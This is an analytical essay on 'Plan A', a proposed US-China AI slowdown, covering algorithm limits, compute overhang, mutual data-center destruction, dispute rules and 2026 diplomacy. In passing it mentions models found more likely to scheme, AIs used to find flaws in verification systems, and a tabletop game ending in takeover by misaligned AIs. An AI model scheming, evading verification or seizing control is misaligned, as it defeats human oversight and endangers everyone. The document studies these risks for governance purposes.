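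A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagined how this might go wrong. An Indian company publishes a paper about a dataset that makes its model smoother to use, and a lenient national regulator approves it. Academics elsewhere notice that the model also seems smarter, although standard tests don't show it, and they find the paper too vague to reproduce. They write to an American agency with 200 staff, which is also handling complaints about a European model's bias against minorities, overly persuasive Brazilian models and an ocean computing cluster that is harming fish. By the time the agency makes progress with the Indian regulator, companies in Europe and America have apparently copied the technique.

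A month later, new tests suggest that the technique may make models more likely to scheme. The American president must then persuade other leaders to give up a technique their companies already use, based on a score that few people understand. The participant thought that such a system could slow algorithmic progress by at most a factor of two, and that companies and countries willing to bend the rules would gain the most. The factor of two is a guess, but the story shows how a rule can fail even if nobody hides chips or openly breaks the agreement.

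A reader of the Forethought essay raised the same difficulty against Davidson. Software-led growth seemed less predictable to this reader because somebody might invent a method that learned continually from much less data, and Washington and Beijing would have to argue about which research to allow. The objection is fair, but it also applies to Plan A, since both strategies require governments to control the speed of algorithmic progress. Davidson would let it continue slowly, while Plan A would hold it close to zero, which may be harder.

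Defenders of Plan A can reply that big surprises are rare. One commenter under Mowshowitz's roundup said there were few past examples of sudden architectural improvements that worked with much less compute than the frontier used. People have long thought about brain-like designs without success, which suggests that they are hard to find. This is some reason to worry less about breakthroughs, but the story about the Indian company concerns small improvements, which are common.

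Governments could measure the total gain in algorithmic efficiency instead of judging every change. They could regularly train a standard model with the latest methods and record how much compute it took to reach a fixed level of performance. If efficiency had risen by more than the agreed amount, they could suspend experiments or lower the limit on training runs. Public research would make this easier, because anyone could repeat the measurement. The measurement would still miss improvements that appeared only on other tasks or at larger scales.

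#### Limiting research through chips

They could also limit the compute available for experiments. As a near-term step, 80,000 Hours lists a rule requiring companies to use 80 percent of their compute to serve customers and 20 percent for research. If companies had been using half for research, this would cut their research compute by a factor of 2.5. The AI Futures Project guesses that a tenfold cut would make an intelligence explosion 6 times slower, which would mean that a 2.5-fold cut makes it about twice as slow.

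But a fixed percentage would fail under chip-led growth. After a 100-fold increase in chips, 20 percent of the new stock would be 40 times as large as 50 percent of the old stock, so companies could run far more experiments while obeying the rule. Plan A would therefore need an absolute limit on research compute, or strict limits on the experiments themselves. Otherwise, companies could use the added chips to develop the algorithms the plan is meant to avoid. The AI Futures Project lists the effect of limiting large experiments as an open question, and says that if regulating algorithms this way doesn't work, governments may have to limit overall compute instead.

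A variant of Plan A would do that from the start. A participant who had worked on the scenario called it "Plan A*" in the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement. Governments would keep much of the original agreement but tightly restrict the supply of chips. They would not try to stop algorithmic progress directly, but would expect the chip shortage to slow it. The participant thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. The AI Futures Project says limiting capabilities mainly through compute would address Davidson's concern and be "more enforceable" than its own version.

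The estimate of 15 to 30 years depends on how much a chip shortage slows research. Suppose superintelligence needs a further 10,000-fold gain in effective compute, all of it from algorithms. At the historical rate of about 3-fold a year, that would take a little over eight years. The shortage would have to reduce the yearly gain to about 1.85-fold to stretch this to 15 years, or to about 1.36-fold to stretch it to 30. Such a slowdown is possible if compute is as important to research as Whitfill and colleagues believe, but automated researchers could make it much harder to achieve.

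This variant's rules are the simplest to enforce, since regulators could leave most small software changes alone. But it gives up some of the advantage of large, readable models, because companies short of chips would have a strong reason to adopt anything more efficient, including neuralese. Governments would probably still have to ban neuralese, even if they left other algorithmic research alone.

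### Matching openness to the source of growth

Published research gives a covert project much of the gain when progress comes from algorithms, but little it can use when nearly all progress comes from chips. Growth through better algorithms therefore requires secrecy that growth through more chips does not.

That secrecy would again let companies profit from finding better algorithms, just when regulators wanted algorithms to improve slowly. Governments could reduce the problem by making declared companies share methods with each other inside the secure sites. No company would then profit much from a discovery, but more people would know each secret.

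The table shows which transparency option fits each strategy best.

| Strategy | Best fit | Why | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-led growth, with algorithms held nearly still | Total research transparency | Few new methods leak, and outsiders can help spot forbidden ones | Regulators must stop many small software improvements while research compute grows |
| Software-led growth, with chips frozen | Algorithmic security, or filtered transparency with heavy redactions | New methods are the main source of progress, and a covert project could use them | Few people can check the safety cases, and some methods will leak anyway |
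| Tight limits on chips, with most algorithms left unregulated | Filtered transparency, with more redaction if algorithms improve quickly | Leaks still matter, but inspectors can enforce the main limit by counting chips | A shortage of chips rewards efficient methods, including ones that nobody can read |

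## What happens if the agreement breaks down?

Growth through more chips gives a covert project little to copy, but it also leaves a huge number of chips that their owners could switch to unrestricted AI research if the agreement ended. In his essay for Forethought, Davidson calls this compute overhang "dry tinder". He imagines a city that stops a fire outside its gates, then builds huge flammable structures to study and steer it. He admits the analogy is flawed, since this fire has to pass through the city eventually and could make everyone rich if it does so safely.

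*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by one of the plan's co-authors, grants that the overhang could easily lead to more risk than having no slowdown. It cites another co-author's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or degrading significantly in its first ten years, which is about 7 percent a year if the risk is spread evenly. The article puts the risk of a covert project overtaking the agreement, or getting close enough to force the other parties to act, at around 20 percent. These are personal judgments, but they make breakdown or significant degradation more likely than a successful covert project.

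### How fast could a race go?

Davidson combines the plan's two 100-fold increases in chips, by 2033 and by 2040, with the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about 5 times faster. A 100-fold increase is two tenfold increases, and a 10,000-fold increase is four:

5 × 5 = 25

5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625

If the explosion would have taken a year without the extra chips, it would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040. The growth rates and the factor of 5 come from the AI Futures Project. Davidson also assumes that the factor stays the same through four tenfold increases, and uses a year as an example duration.

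The result depends heavily on the factor. The group's 80 percent range for a tenfold cut in compute was a slowdown of 3.5 to 8 times, so the table includes both ends. It also includes a case in which ten times the compute only doubles the speed. The last column applies the same factor to the covert project with 1/200 of the declared researchers' compute.

| Speed-up from each tenfold increase | A year's progress in 2033 takes | A year's progress in 2040 takes | A project with 1/200 of the compute is slower by |
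|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 months (4 times faster) | 23 days (16 times) | 5 times |
| 3.5 times | 30 days (12 times) | 2.4 days (150 times) | 18 times |
| 5 times | 15 days (25 times) | 14 hours (625 times) | 41 times |
| 8 times | 6 days (64 times) | 2 hours (4,096 times) | 120 times |

The more AI progress depends on compute, the less a small hidden cluster can achieve, but the more dangerous the overhang becomes if the agreement collapses. No single assumption about how much compute matters therefore justifies dismissing both dangers.

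Kokotajlo gave a milder example than Davidson's. He told 80,000 Hours that if companies were a year from superintelligence in 2029, they might be only a month away in 2033. This 12-fold speed-up matches the 3.5 row of the table. He counted only the added chips, but companies would also have made progress during the agreement, so they would have less left to do.

The figures for 2040 are much less certain than those for 2033, because some parts of research take time however many chips are available. Suppose 5 percent of the original year, or 18 days, is spent waiting for things that extra compute can't speed up. Then the explosion would take about 32 days in 2033 and 19 days in 2040, and the second 100-fold increase in chips would hardly matter. Very capable AI systems might find ways around some of the waiting, but they would have to avoid nearly all of it for the explosion to take only 14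 hours.

The harm from the overhang also depends on what would have happened without the agreement. Davidson points out that if an ordinary race is already 99 percent likely to kill everyone, making it 100 times faster can't make things much worse. But suppose the risk of extinction was 10 percent, and a shortage of compute would have prevented an intelligence explosion. An agreement that let companies build 100 times as many chips and then collapsed could cause one.

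### Published methods that nobody may use

Software methods can accumulate in the same way, because under Plan A companies would publish even those that governments then banned. A defector could adopt every banned method at once while everyone else still obeyed the rules.

If the stock of chips had grown 100-fold and the banned methods would make each chip 10 times as productive, a defector's effective compute could rise to 1,000 times what the same share of the world's chips provided at the start. The jump would not be quite instant, because some methods would fail, having never been tried at full scale, and training a new model takes time.

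Secrecy would reduce the number of people who could do this. Under filtered transparency, small companies and third countries might know little about the banned methods, but the American and Chinese governments would know most of them. Under algorithmic security, the methods would stay on the sealed sites until the agreement collapsed and the researchers went home. Governments could also ban dangerous research before it produced anything to publish, but in the scenario's example of continual learning, regulators paid attention only after the research showed promising results.

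Davidson also worries about how many parties could race. As chips spread to more countries and everyone can read the leaders' methods, more companies and governments could start a dangerously fast explosion. Suppose each capable party has a 2 percent chance of defecting each year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one defection in ten years is then 33 percent with two parties and 87 percent with ten.

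In reality the decisions wouldn't be independent, and fear could make the odds worse. If one secret project could reach superintelligence within a week and use it to dominate everyone else, a government that suspected a rival of planning this would be tempted to go first. Plan A spreads AI among many companies and countries so that none becomes too powerful, but this works only while all of them keep to the agreement.

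### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A tries to solve these problems by making the new chips easy for a rival to destroy. Each side would be able to eliminate the data centers that the other had built since the agreement began, so that a collapse would return the world to something like its earlier stock of chips. Kokotajlo recommended two methods to 80,000 Hours and would use both:

- The United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada, within easy reach of the United States. If either side moved to seize the other's sites, the staff would presumably wreck the chips before leaving.
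- American chips would run only while they kept receiving a code from China, and Chinese chips would need one from the United States. Withholding the code would stop them.

The odd locations are meant to reduce the danger of war. If China had to fire missiles at data centers in Northern Virginia, just outside Washington, the attack could easily become a world war. *Five counterintuitive insights* argues that sites far from the rival would also be worse because the two sides might fight over them, one might seize and hold them, or neither might bother to destroy them. In Mongolia, the United States could not defend its chips against China, but it could keep China from getting them.

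The idea resembles what Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive attempt to dominate AI alone. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI* sets out the case for encouraging this. If no country can build superintelligence without suffering sabotage, each country has to develop AI on terms that its rivals at least tacitly accept. Plan A would write this vulnerability to sabotage into an agreement instead of relying on each country to find its own way of attacking the other.

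Canada and Mongolia would have to agree to host the data centers. One critic in Mowshowitz's roundup of reactions couldn't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of them, especially if Canada was chosen because it was a soft target for the United States. Mowshowitz doesn't think this would be an especially hard part of the problem if the economics worked. Kokotajlo would accept other hosts, and expects some countries to volunteer because they would gain money and influence. But the hosts would also be able to destroy the data centers, so the United States and China would have another party to worry about.

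Chips in people's homes would remain outside this system. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says that Plan A would leave laptops and phones alone unless production was heading for about twice its current level. Governments might then limit production with tradable permits or require a redesign that made the chips unsuitable for training AI. At current growth rates, production would reach that level in the mid-2030s.

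### Could a rival respond in time?

The threat works only if the other side notices a violation quickly. If detection took three days, a 15-day explosion would already be a fifth complete, and a 14-hour one would be over. In Davidson's account, a defector might undermine the verification system, start the explosion in secret, and keep copying the weights and new methods somewhere safe. It would also get ready to defend its own data centers and to attack its rival's as soon as anyone noticed.

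A research campus's narrow outgoing link would help a little. At 1 megabyte a second, it could send only about 50 gigabytes in 14 hours, a small fraction of a 2-terabyte model. But a government that had taken control of the building could carry the drives out, unless foreign guards or inspectors stopped it.

The defector would also have millions of expert-level AIs that it could use to find flaws in the verification system. Davidson suggests that AIs everywhere should refuse to do this, but he acknowledges that people trying to strengthen the system would need to study the same flaws.

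Kokotajlo proposes total research transparency as a way to detect violations. He told 80,000 Hours that if government auditors came once a month, a company could wait for them to leave and know it had weeks before the next visit. With public logs, competitors and other governments could watch the work as it happened. This would improve on occasional audits, but continuous monitoring by on-site auditors would provide much of the same benefit. A defector would also start by keeping its work out of the logs, and detection would then depend on checking the chips themselves.

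After detecting a violation, the rival would have to act fast. Troops might take days to reach the sites. The defector could disrupt its rival's military operations, fly in its own soldiers to protect the data centers, or disable the mechanism that lets the rival stop the chips. Davidson suggests banning each country's armed forces from the area around its own data centers.

The arrangement gets harder with more than two powers. Suppose Europe catches up and puts some data centers within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States could no longer destroy all of Europe's compute by itself, so it would have to trust China to destroy the rest. If China and Europe broke the agreement together, the United States couldn't stop them.

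Good enough compute verification would certainly make detection faster and might help protect the mechanism that stops the chips, but it would do much less to make a government willing to act on what it detected. A reader replying to the Forethought essay was more optimistic, and thought that such verification would solve most of these problems.

### Would a rival be willing to respond?

Davidson worries most about the agreement breaking down, and he thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons counts against the plan. Under nuclear deterrence, neither side launches because it expects the other to launch back. In Plan A, destroying data centers is what invites retaliation. If the United States broke the agreement and China destroyed the American data centers, China would expect to lose its own. The fear of retaliation that stops a nuclear attack would therefore discourage China from punishing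 the violation.

A rough way to describe China's choice is that it should destroy the data centers only if

p × L > C

Destroying the data centers would be worthwhile for China only if p × L were greater than C, where p is the chance that letting the United States continue would end in disaster for China, L is how much China would lose in that disaster, and C is how much it would lose through retaliation. If C were 60 percent of the economy and L were the whole economy, p would have to be above 60 percent. If China's leaders also feared for their people's lives or their own rule, L would be much larger and a smaller p would be enough. The comparison assumes that destroying the data centers would end the danger, but it might not if the United States had already copied the weights.

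C would be enormous and would grow every year. Destroying data centers wouldn't be enough, because the defector could use its chip factories to replace them, and its robots to replace the factories. Plan A would therefore put factories and robots in special zones where the rival could destroy them too. Davidson concludes that carrying out the threat would mean destroying most of the physical economy. He notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to remove export controls on its chips, and expects far greater pressure against this. Presidents also change, and public support for the agreement might fade.

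Kokotajlo accepts that the cost of destroying the chips would be huge, but he thinks this is useful because governments might otherwise threaten each other's chips over a trade dispute. He wants destruction to be a last resort against something even more frightening, such as a rival about to gain complete dominance. Governments would handle smaller disagreements with tariffs and ordinary diplomacy.

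Kokotajlo also described how the threat could fail. After several years, a new American president who is enthusiastic about AI takes office, and American companies claim to have found a safe path to superintelligence. Other governments aren't convinced, but they think things will probably turn out fine and don't want to wreck their economies over a risk that may come to nothing. The United States assumes they won't carry out the threat and goes ahead. Kokotajlo said this worried him, but he still considered it a massive improvement on the present course, because people would have had years to study and criticize the safety case.

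This reply is convincing if governments hold back because the danger really has become small, but less so if they do it because the economic cost is unbearable or because they have misjudged the safety case. Kokotajlo himself considers bad decisions by regulators the plan's greatest danger. If regulators mistakenly let the project go ahead, the explosion would be much faster than if nobody had slowed down.

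Davidson's possible fix is to have highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centers when they detect a violation, without waiting for human approval. That would make the threat believable, but it would require almost perfect detection. If inspectors made 1,000 checks a month and only one in a million gave a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years would still be 11 percent. With the decision automated, a single false alarm could destroy much of the world economy.

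A temporary shutdown seems a better first response. Because the chips need continuing permission to run, a government could withhold it for a day while it investigated. The other side would probably do the same, but losing a day's computing would hurt both sides less than losing most of their industry. A government might actually carry out a threat that small, provided the defector hadn't already disabled the permission mechanism.

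### The balance between the United States and China

A collapse would also change which country was ahead. Besides the chips in use, Plan A lets countries keep reserves in "cold storage", which would survive if they destroyed everything else. The reserves are supposed to reflect the balance of power before the agreement. Davidson gives these figures for 2040:

| | United States | China | Rest of the world | American compute relative to China's |
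|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute in 2040 | 35% | 20% | 45% | 1.75 times |
| Reserves in storage | 80% | 8% | 12% | 10 times |

If the agreement ended and nobody destroyed anything, China would have more than half as much compute as the United States, compared with a tenth before. If both sides destroyed the new chips, the United States would regain its tenfold lead. China would therefore lose most of its relative position as well as its chips, which makes it less likely to punish an American violation. The United States would have the opposite incentive. China would know that, in a crisis, the United States might even find it attractive for both countries' new data centers to be destroyed.

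Destroying the chips wouldn't restore the old balance in software. China would keep the published algorithms and, most likely, frontier chip technology, even if it lost every new data center. The reserves would also be more powerful than when the countries stored them. If public research had made chips 10 times as productive, each reserve could do 10 times as much work as the same chips could before the agreement.

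Davidson fears that China could become dominant because of its industrial advantage, and thinks the likely result would be a single global dictator. He calls this objection "far from decisive", since he expects Plan A to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by more than it increases the risk of Chinese dominance. But he would like versions of the plan that do more to preserve the current balance.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that China doesn't beat the United States in Plan A, because the United States keeps its lead in compute throughout. Davidson's figures are consistent with this, but they also show how much that lead would shrink. Restricting access to American research would preserve more of the American lead in methods.

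Any change that protected one side would probably alienate the other. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that sharing algorithms and giving Chinese companies time to catch up are the concessions most likely to make Washington reject the deal. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment. The reserves raise the same problem on a smaller scale. They reassure the United States because they would restore its tenfold lead, but China would have to agree to that in advance.

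### Would it be safer to dismantle the chip industry?

A halt could avoid most of the overhang if governments also destroyed many existing chips, along with the factories and specialized machines that make new ones. Anyone who wanted to race after the halt ended would first have to rebuild the industry, which would probably take years and give other countries time to notice and respond.

A small hidden stock of chips would matter more under a halt than under Plan A. If Plan A's declared stock had reached 20 billion H100e, a hidden stock of 100,000 would equal 1/200,000 of it. If a halt had left only a million H100e in declared use, the same hidden stock would equal a tenth of that. Kokotajlo argued in the interview that declared projects could adjust their speed to stay ahead of a suspected covert one under Plan A, but not under a halt.

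On the other hand, a covert project that succeeded under Plan A would have a lot of existing hardware to take over. It might gain control of a few percent of the world's huge data centers, or of robots already at work. After a halt that had dismantled the chip industry, by contrast, it would have to build most of its industrial strength from nothing, and intelligence services would have a good chance of noticing.

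The choice therefore depends on how long each agreement would last and what would remain after it collapsed. Kokotajlo objects to Plan S, the AI Futures Project's version of a halt, mainly because it probably wouldn't last forever and AI progress would then resume at full speed. He said he might support something like it if he were convinced that governments could keep stable agreements for decades. *Five counterintuitive insights* uses the 50 percent estimate to argue that Plan S is worse than Plan A. But the same estimate makes the overhang a more serious problem for Plan A, which would leave far more chips to race with unless the two sides destroyed them. Plan A's advantage would have to come from the safety research completed before the collapse.

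One of the group's tabletop exercises, in which players act as governments, companies and AIs, illustrates what could happen if that research doesn't get done. About ten of these games began with an informal agreement between the US and China to try something like Plan A, and their outcomes were much better on average than those of the group's other games. In one of the ten, however, the players limited the compute used for AI development without looking at what it was used for. They kept tightening the limits, and few people could study the models, so alignment research made little progress in several years. A new American administration then removed the limits and raced to superintelligence, and misaligned AIs took over.

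Kokotajlo recalled something like this happening about twice. The games are too few, and depend too much on the players' assumptions, to show how likely such a failure is. But in this case a change of government ended the slowdown, and better inspections would not have prevented that.

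## Who would set the rules, and would companies and governments agree?

Even if both governments still support a slowdown, it can fail because they can't agree on what to ban. Inspections and public logs may show that a company has a new training method. Somebody then has to judge whether the method is too dangerous to use, and needs the legal power to ban it.

### Deciding what to ban

1a3orn calls the AI Futures Project's plan only half of a deal. The plan explains at length how governments would monitor all use of compute and how each could destroy the other's chips, but says almost nothing about how they would settle a disagreement before anyone destroyed chips. In the scenario's dispute over continual learning, the two presidents shout, threaten and bargain until Xi accepts a ban. The plan's general rule is that a practice becomes illegal everywhere once a majority of nations, "weighted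 by bargaining clout", considers it unsafe.

1a3orn argues that countries sign agreements largely to avoid this kind of bargaining. The World Trade Organization, for example, has a dispute procedure meant to produce different results than a contest of strength would. But such procedures are fragile. The WTO's appeals body lost the ability to hear cases in December 2019 because the United States was blocking new appointments.

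One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and still thought it had chosen well. The author argued that public research and the mutual threat to chips would improve on the present situation even if governments had to improvise case by case, and said the team would gladly adopt any better structure that was proposed. 1a3orn answered that the missing procedure is itself a reason not to sign, because each government would be putting its economy at the mercy of its greatest rival. 1a3orn's argument seems stronger. The author's reply explains why the world might be safer after a deal, but not what would happen to a government that lost a dispute, which a government will want to know before it joins.

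Nuclear deterrence has the advantage of clearer warning. Radar can show both sides that missiles are in the air, whereas the warning of an AI takeoff might come from a panel of experts who disagree with each other.

Suppose a Chinese company invents a model architecture that needs only a fifth of the usual compute and makes the model's reasoning much easier to trace. Chinese regulators want to allow it because inspectors could check safety cases more reliably. American regulators want to ban it because it would also help covert projects. If 67 percent of the gain leaked, which is what Plan A guesses for total research transparency, a covert project would become about 3 times as efficient. The two sides could agree on every measurement and still disagree about the ban, because one worries more about misaligned models and the other about hidden chips. National interest would probably matter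 too, since the country with fewer chips has more to gain from an architecture that needs less compute.

The outcome then depends on the decision rule.

| Decision rule | Result in this case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Both governments must approve a new method | Companies can't use it, and inspectors lose a better way to check models | Either side can block a useful method to win a concession elsewhere |
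| Both governments must agree to a ban | Companies may use it | One side can protect a dangerous method that its own companies profit from |
| Other countries break the tie | Depends on who votes | Neither side will accept voters it expects to favor the other |
| Leaders bargain over each case | Depends on leverage and temperament | Any hard case can become a crisis |

If two governments each independently objected to 30 percent of new methods, requiring both to approve a method would ban 51 percent of them, while requiring both to agree to a ban would stop only 9 percent. In practice their objections would overlap, which would narrow the gap, but the choice of rule could still matter more than the quality of the evidence.

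The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty requires both governments to approve monitored training runs, so a run is banned if they disagree. That rule suits a halt, where doing nothing is the safe default. It would do more harm under Plan A, which depends on some progress.

Governments could have fewer crises if they agreed on triggers in advance. IFP proposes something similar for American policy on automated AI research. Officials would identify activities likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff toward applications or safety research. Negotiators can discuss a threshold more calmly before anyone has a product at stake. In the example, however, a limit on efficiency gains would ban the new architecture even though it would pass a readability test. The two governments would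 still have to decide how much extra readability justifies a given gain in efficiency. A few months' trial on small models might help them decide, and either side could end it without much loss.

### The power to enforce a decision

Even a good procedure needs institutions that can carry out its decisions. Friedman argues that Plan A confuses the ability to detect a violation with the ability to govern. Outside evaluators with access to public research would reduce the technical knowledge a regulator needs in-house, but they would not give it legal authority, a way to hear disputes or the power to enforce a ruling.

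He also thinks the plan wrongly assumes that a frightened president could get the whole American government to act together. Private companies own the laboratories and data centers, Congress controls legislation and spending, states influence energy and construction, and courts rule on property and constitutional claims. A formal treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 senators can block one if all 100 vote. A president could make a less formal agreement alone, but the next president could more easily abandon it.

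Friedman says China's government is good at directing companies and building infrastructure but poorly suited to independent auditing, truthful disclosure of military-linked work and outside limits on the Communist Party. In his view, Plan A gives America Chinese-style command over industry and gives China American-style openness.

Séb Krier has nearly the opposite fear, that the plan would give the state too much power, with a small elite choosing which research to permit and capping the world's compute. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* denies that the plan creates a central planner. Private companies would choose their own approaches to alignment, and regulators would ban only the most obviously dangerous practices. The response adds that the government already has power over companies, for example through the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct industry for national defense,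 and through export controls, which can cut off a company's revenue.

The reply is fairly persuasive about companies' freedom to choose safety methods. It is less persuasive about the limits on chips, which Plan A would impose whether or not anyone found a dangerous method. It also doesn't answer Friedman. The power to commandeer a company in an emergency is a weak basis for ten years of routine decisions about algorithms, and it gives no obvious authority to publish the company's research worldwide.

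Companies don't necessarily want to make these decisions themselves. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* favors democratic processes, and argues that the United States is well placed to shape global rules because its government has classified intelligence and security expertise that no company can match. An American process might give a ban legitimacy in the United States, but the Chinese government would have no reason to accept its decision about a Chinese company's architecture.

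### Companies' trade secrets

Publication would remove much of what AI companies can offer investors. The AI Futures Project accepts that total research transparency would "dramatically cut" their profits compared with Plan D, one of the alternatives in its scenario. It rejects Krier's suggestion that the plan treats this effect as minimal, and his description of the plan as de facto nationalization. Krier's underlying objection is that forced publication weakens property rights and the incentive to develop products. The AI Futures Project would welcome weaker incentives for algorithmic research, so the two sides partly disagree about whether the loss would be bad.

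American courts may treat forced disclosure of trade secrets as a taking of property. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property. Monsanto had given a federal agency data about its pesticides. The Court said the government might owe compensation for disclosing data that the company had submitted under a legal guarantee of confidentiality. The government owed nothing for data submitted after a 1978 law took effect, because Monsanto then knew the disclosure terms when it applied for permission to sell its pesticides.

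A government might use that distinction by requiring developers to publish future research as a condition of a license to train frontier models. Two later cases make it less certain that courts would allow this. In 2002, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish cigarette makers' ingredient lists. In 2015, the Supreme Court ruled for raisin growers who had to hand over part of their crop, and refused to treat the ordinary right to sell raisins as a special favor from the government. The Court distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides, and an AI company's lawyers would presumably argue that selling a language model is also an ordinary right.

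The remedy in *Monsanto* was money, so Congress could probably compel publication if it was willing to compensate the companies. If three companies each proved losses of $100 billion, compensation would total $300 billion, at least 30 times the single-digit billions that Kokotajlo estimates for the first verification hardware. This problem would be much smaller under filtered transparency, because auditors with a duty of confidence leave most of a secret's commercial value intact.

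### What each country stands to gain or lose

Plan A predicts that China will want a deal because the United States is ahead in AI and has more chips, so its lead would compound. 1a3orn is less sure, because China is a rising power and may not believe it needs one of the most invasive agreements in history to survive. The American lead in models is perhaps eight months, and China leads in batteries, industrial robots, power plants, rare earths and much else. It is unclear whether the eight months will grow, whether such a lead would bring dominance, or whether Chinese leaders would recognize the danger in time.

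The author who replied agreed that the argument that China would want an agreement would be much weaker if China caught up, but said the United States would then have more reason to sign. The side that is falling behind generally wants a deal more. This makes timing a problem, because both governments have to want an agreement at once. That seems most likely when neither is confident of winning.

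Friedman doubts that better information would change Chinese leaders' minds. They could understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to a stronger international system that exposed sensitive research and constrained the military. The Communist Party treats technological self-reliance as a matter of regime security. Verification would also require trustworthy inspectors, monitoring devices and original chip declarations, as well as trustworthy people to decide what counts as evidence. It can replace some trust between governments, but Friedman is right that much would still be needed.

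China might also fear that an American president would destroy its data centers over something unrelated to AI. Washington worries about China's incentives too, since 1a3orn points out that China could gain by provoking the destruction of both countries' new chips if its economy depends less on AI chips than America's does.

American policy was heading in a different direction in late 2026. IFP wants the government to prepare for cooperation, but seven of its 23 recommendations would extend the American lead, partly through tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines. The lead could give Washington more time and something to trade, but it could also persuade Beijing that safety talks are another form of containment. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), the administration was divided, with the commerce secretary in favor of selling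 chips to China and the treasury secretary more hawkish. Trump said in November that he wanted to sell China only older chips. He also said he wouldn't let American companies build data centers abroad, which would rule out Plan A's idea of placing them in Mongolia.

Other countries have leverage because the chip supply chain depends on a few suppliers, including Taiwan's factories, a Dutch company that makes machines for printing chips, and South Korean memory companies. Friedman expects these governments, along with Japan and the European Union, to bargain for security guarantees, exemptions and access to technology. Taiwan is the hardest case because it could reasonably ask for protection that Beijing would refuse to accept. Krier complains that nothing in the plan covers what happens to Taiwan.

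Countries without chip factories would gain from published algorithms, but they have less power to insist on publication. 1a3orn doubts that China would join any body in which democracies could outvote it. One commenter on the critique was more pessimistic, arguing that the governments carrying out any plan could always choose a version that gave themselves more power. The US and Chinese governments could, for instance, keep the inspections and drop the privacy protections for users. The public might resist this in a democracy, but neither government would need the other to insist on the protections.

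### What companies and governments had agreed by December 2026

The employees' letter of July 28, "Pacing the Frontier", asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development. It didn't ask for an immediate slowdown or for companies to publish their research. IFP notes that its request could cover many different policies, and this vagueness probably helped the letter attract so many signatures. But employees can't commit their employers, and people who agree on building these tools may disagree about when to use them.

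The White House accord of September 29 commits companies, at least on paper, to monitor their models, make an internal team responsible for checking the safeguards, hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee review the results. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the White House accord does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and develop standards together.

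Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce the commitments. Trump opposed federal legislation, and Congress was at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technology had made an earlier House task force's recommendations obsolete. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a start.

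The accord now has a timetable. After a December 3 meeting, the White House said the companies had agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by December 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027, and "will aim" to hold the first board reviews by then. If they keep to this timetable, all six signatories will have outside auditors a year before Illinois requires any. But the published milestones don't cover counting chips, sharing methods or giving another government access.

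Talks between the U.S. and China have moved more slowly. The two countries held their first AI dialogue in September, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Later that month they agreed to continue it and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the U.S. calls the technology "super intelligence" and China calls it AI. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, and the Chinese State Council said it would be in November.

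Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a fuller agenda early that month. He said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Such an exchange falls far short of inspecting each other's data centers, but shared test methods would be useful if the governments ever had to judge the same model.

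Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Trump announced that they had agreed to create "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ reported that nobody had said what these would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. It isn't clear whether this meeting was the exchange due in November or officials held a separate one.

Bessent also said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such commitment in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported Xi as saying that the countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Both leaders evidently see some value in being seen as cautious. But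 Trump said during the same trip that America opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, which would be hard to reconcile with an agreement that included binding limits and foreign inspectors.

### Steps that need less agreement

Friedman sees some hope for cooperation. He would start with narrow duties, limited inspections and concessions that either side could reverse, supported by a neutral way to settle disputes and domestic laws that could survive a change of leadership. The table compares four possible steps.

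| Step | Who would see what | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports between governments | Each government sees the incidents that the other chooses to report | Either government, by staying silent |
| Wider embedded assessment | Assessors see internal models, methods and tests; the public sees their reports | Companies, unless Congress or a state makes it compulsory |
| Disclosure to rival companies | Competitors' experts see selected methods or safety findings | The company with the most to lose; possibly the courts |
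| Verification built in advance | Engineers and officials learn which claims about chips they can check | Congress, by refusing money; China, by rejecting devices it had no part in testing |

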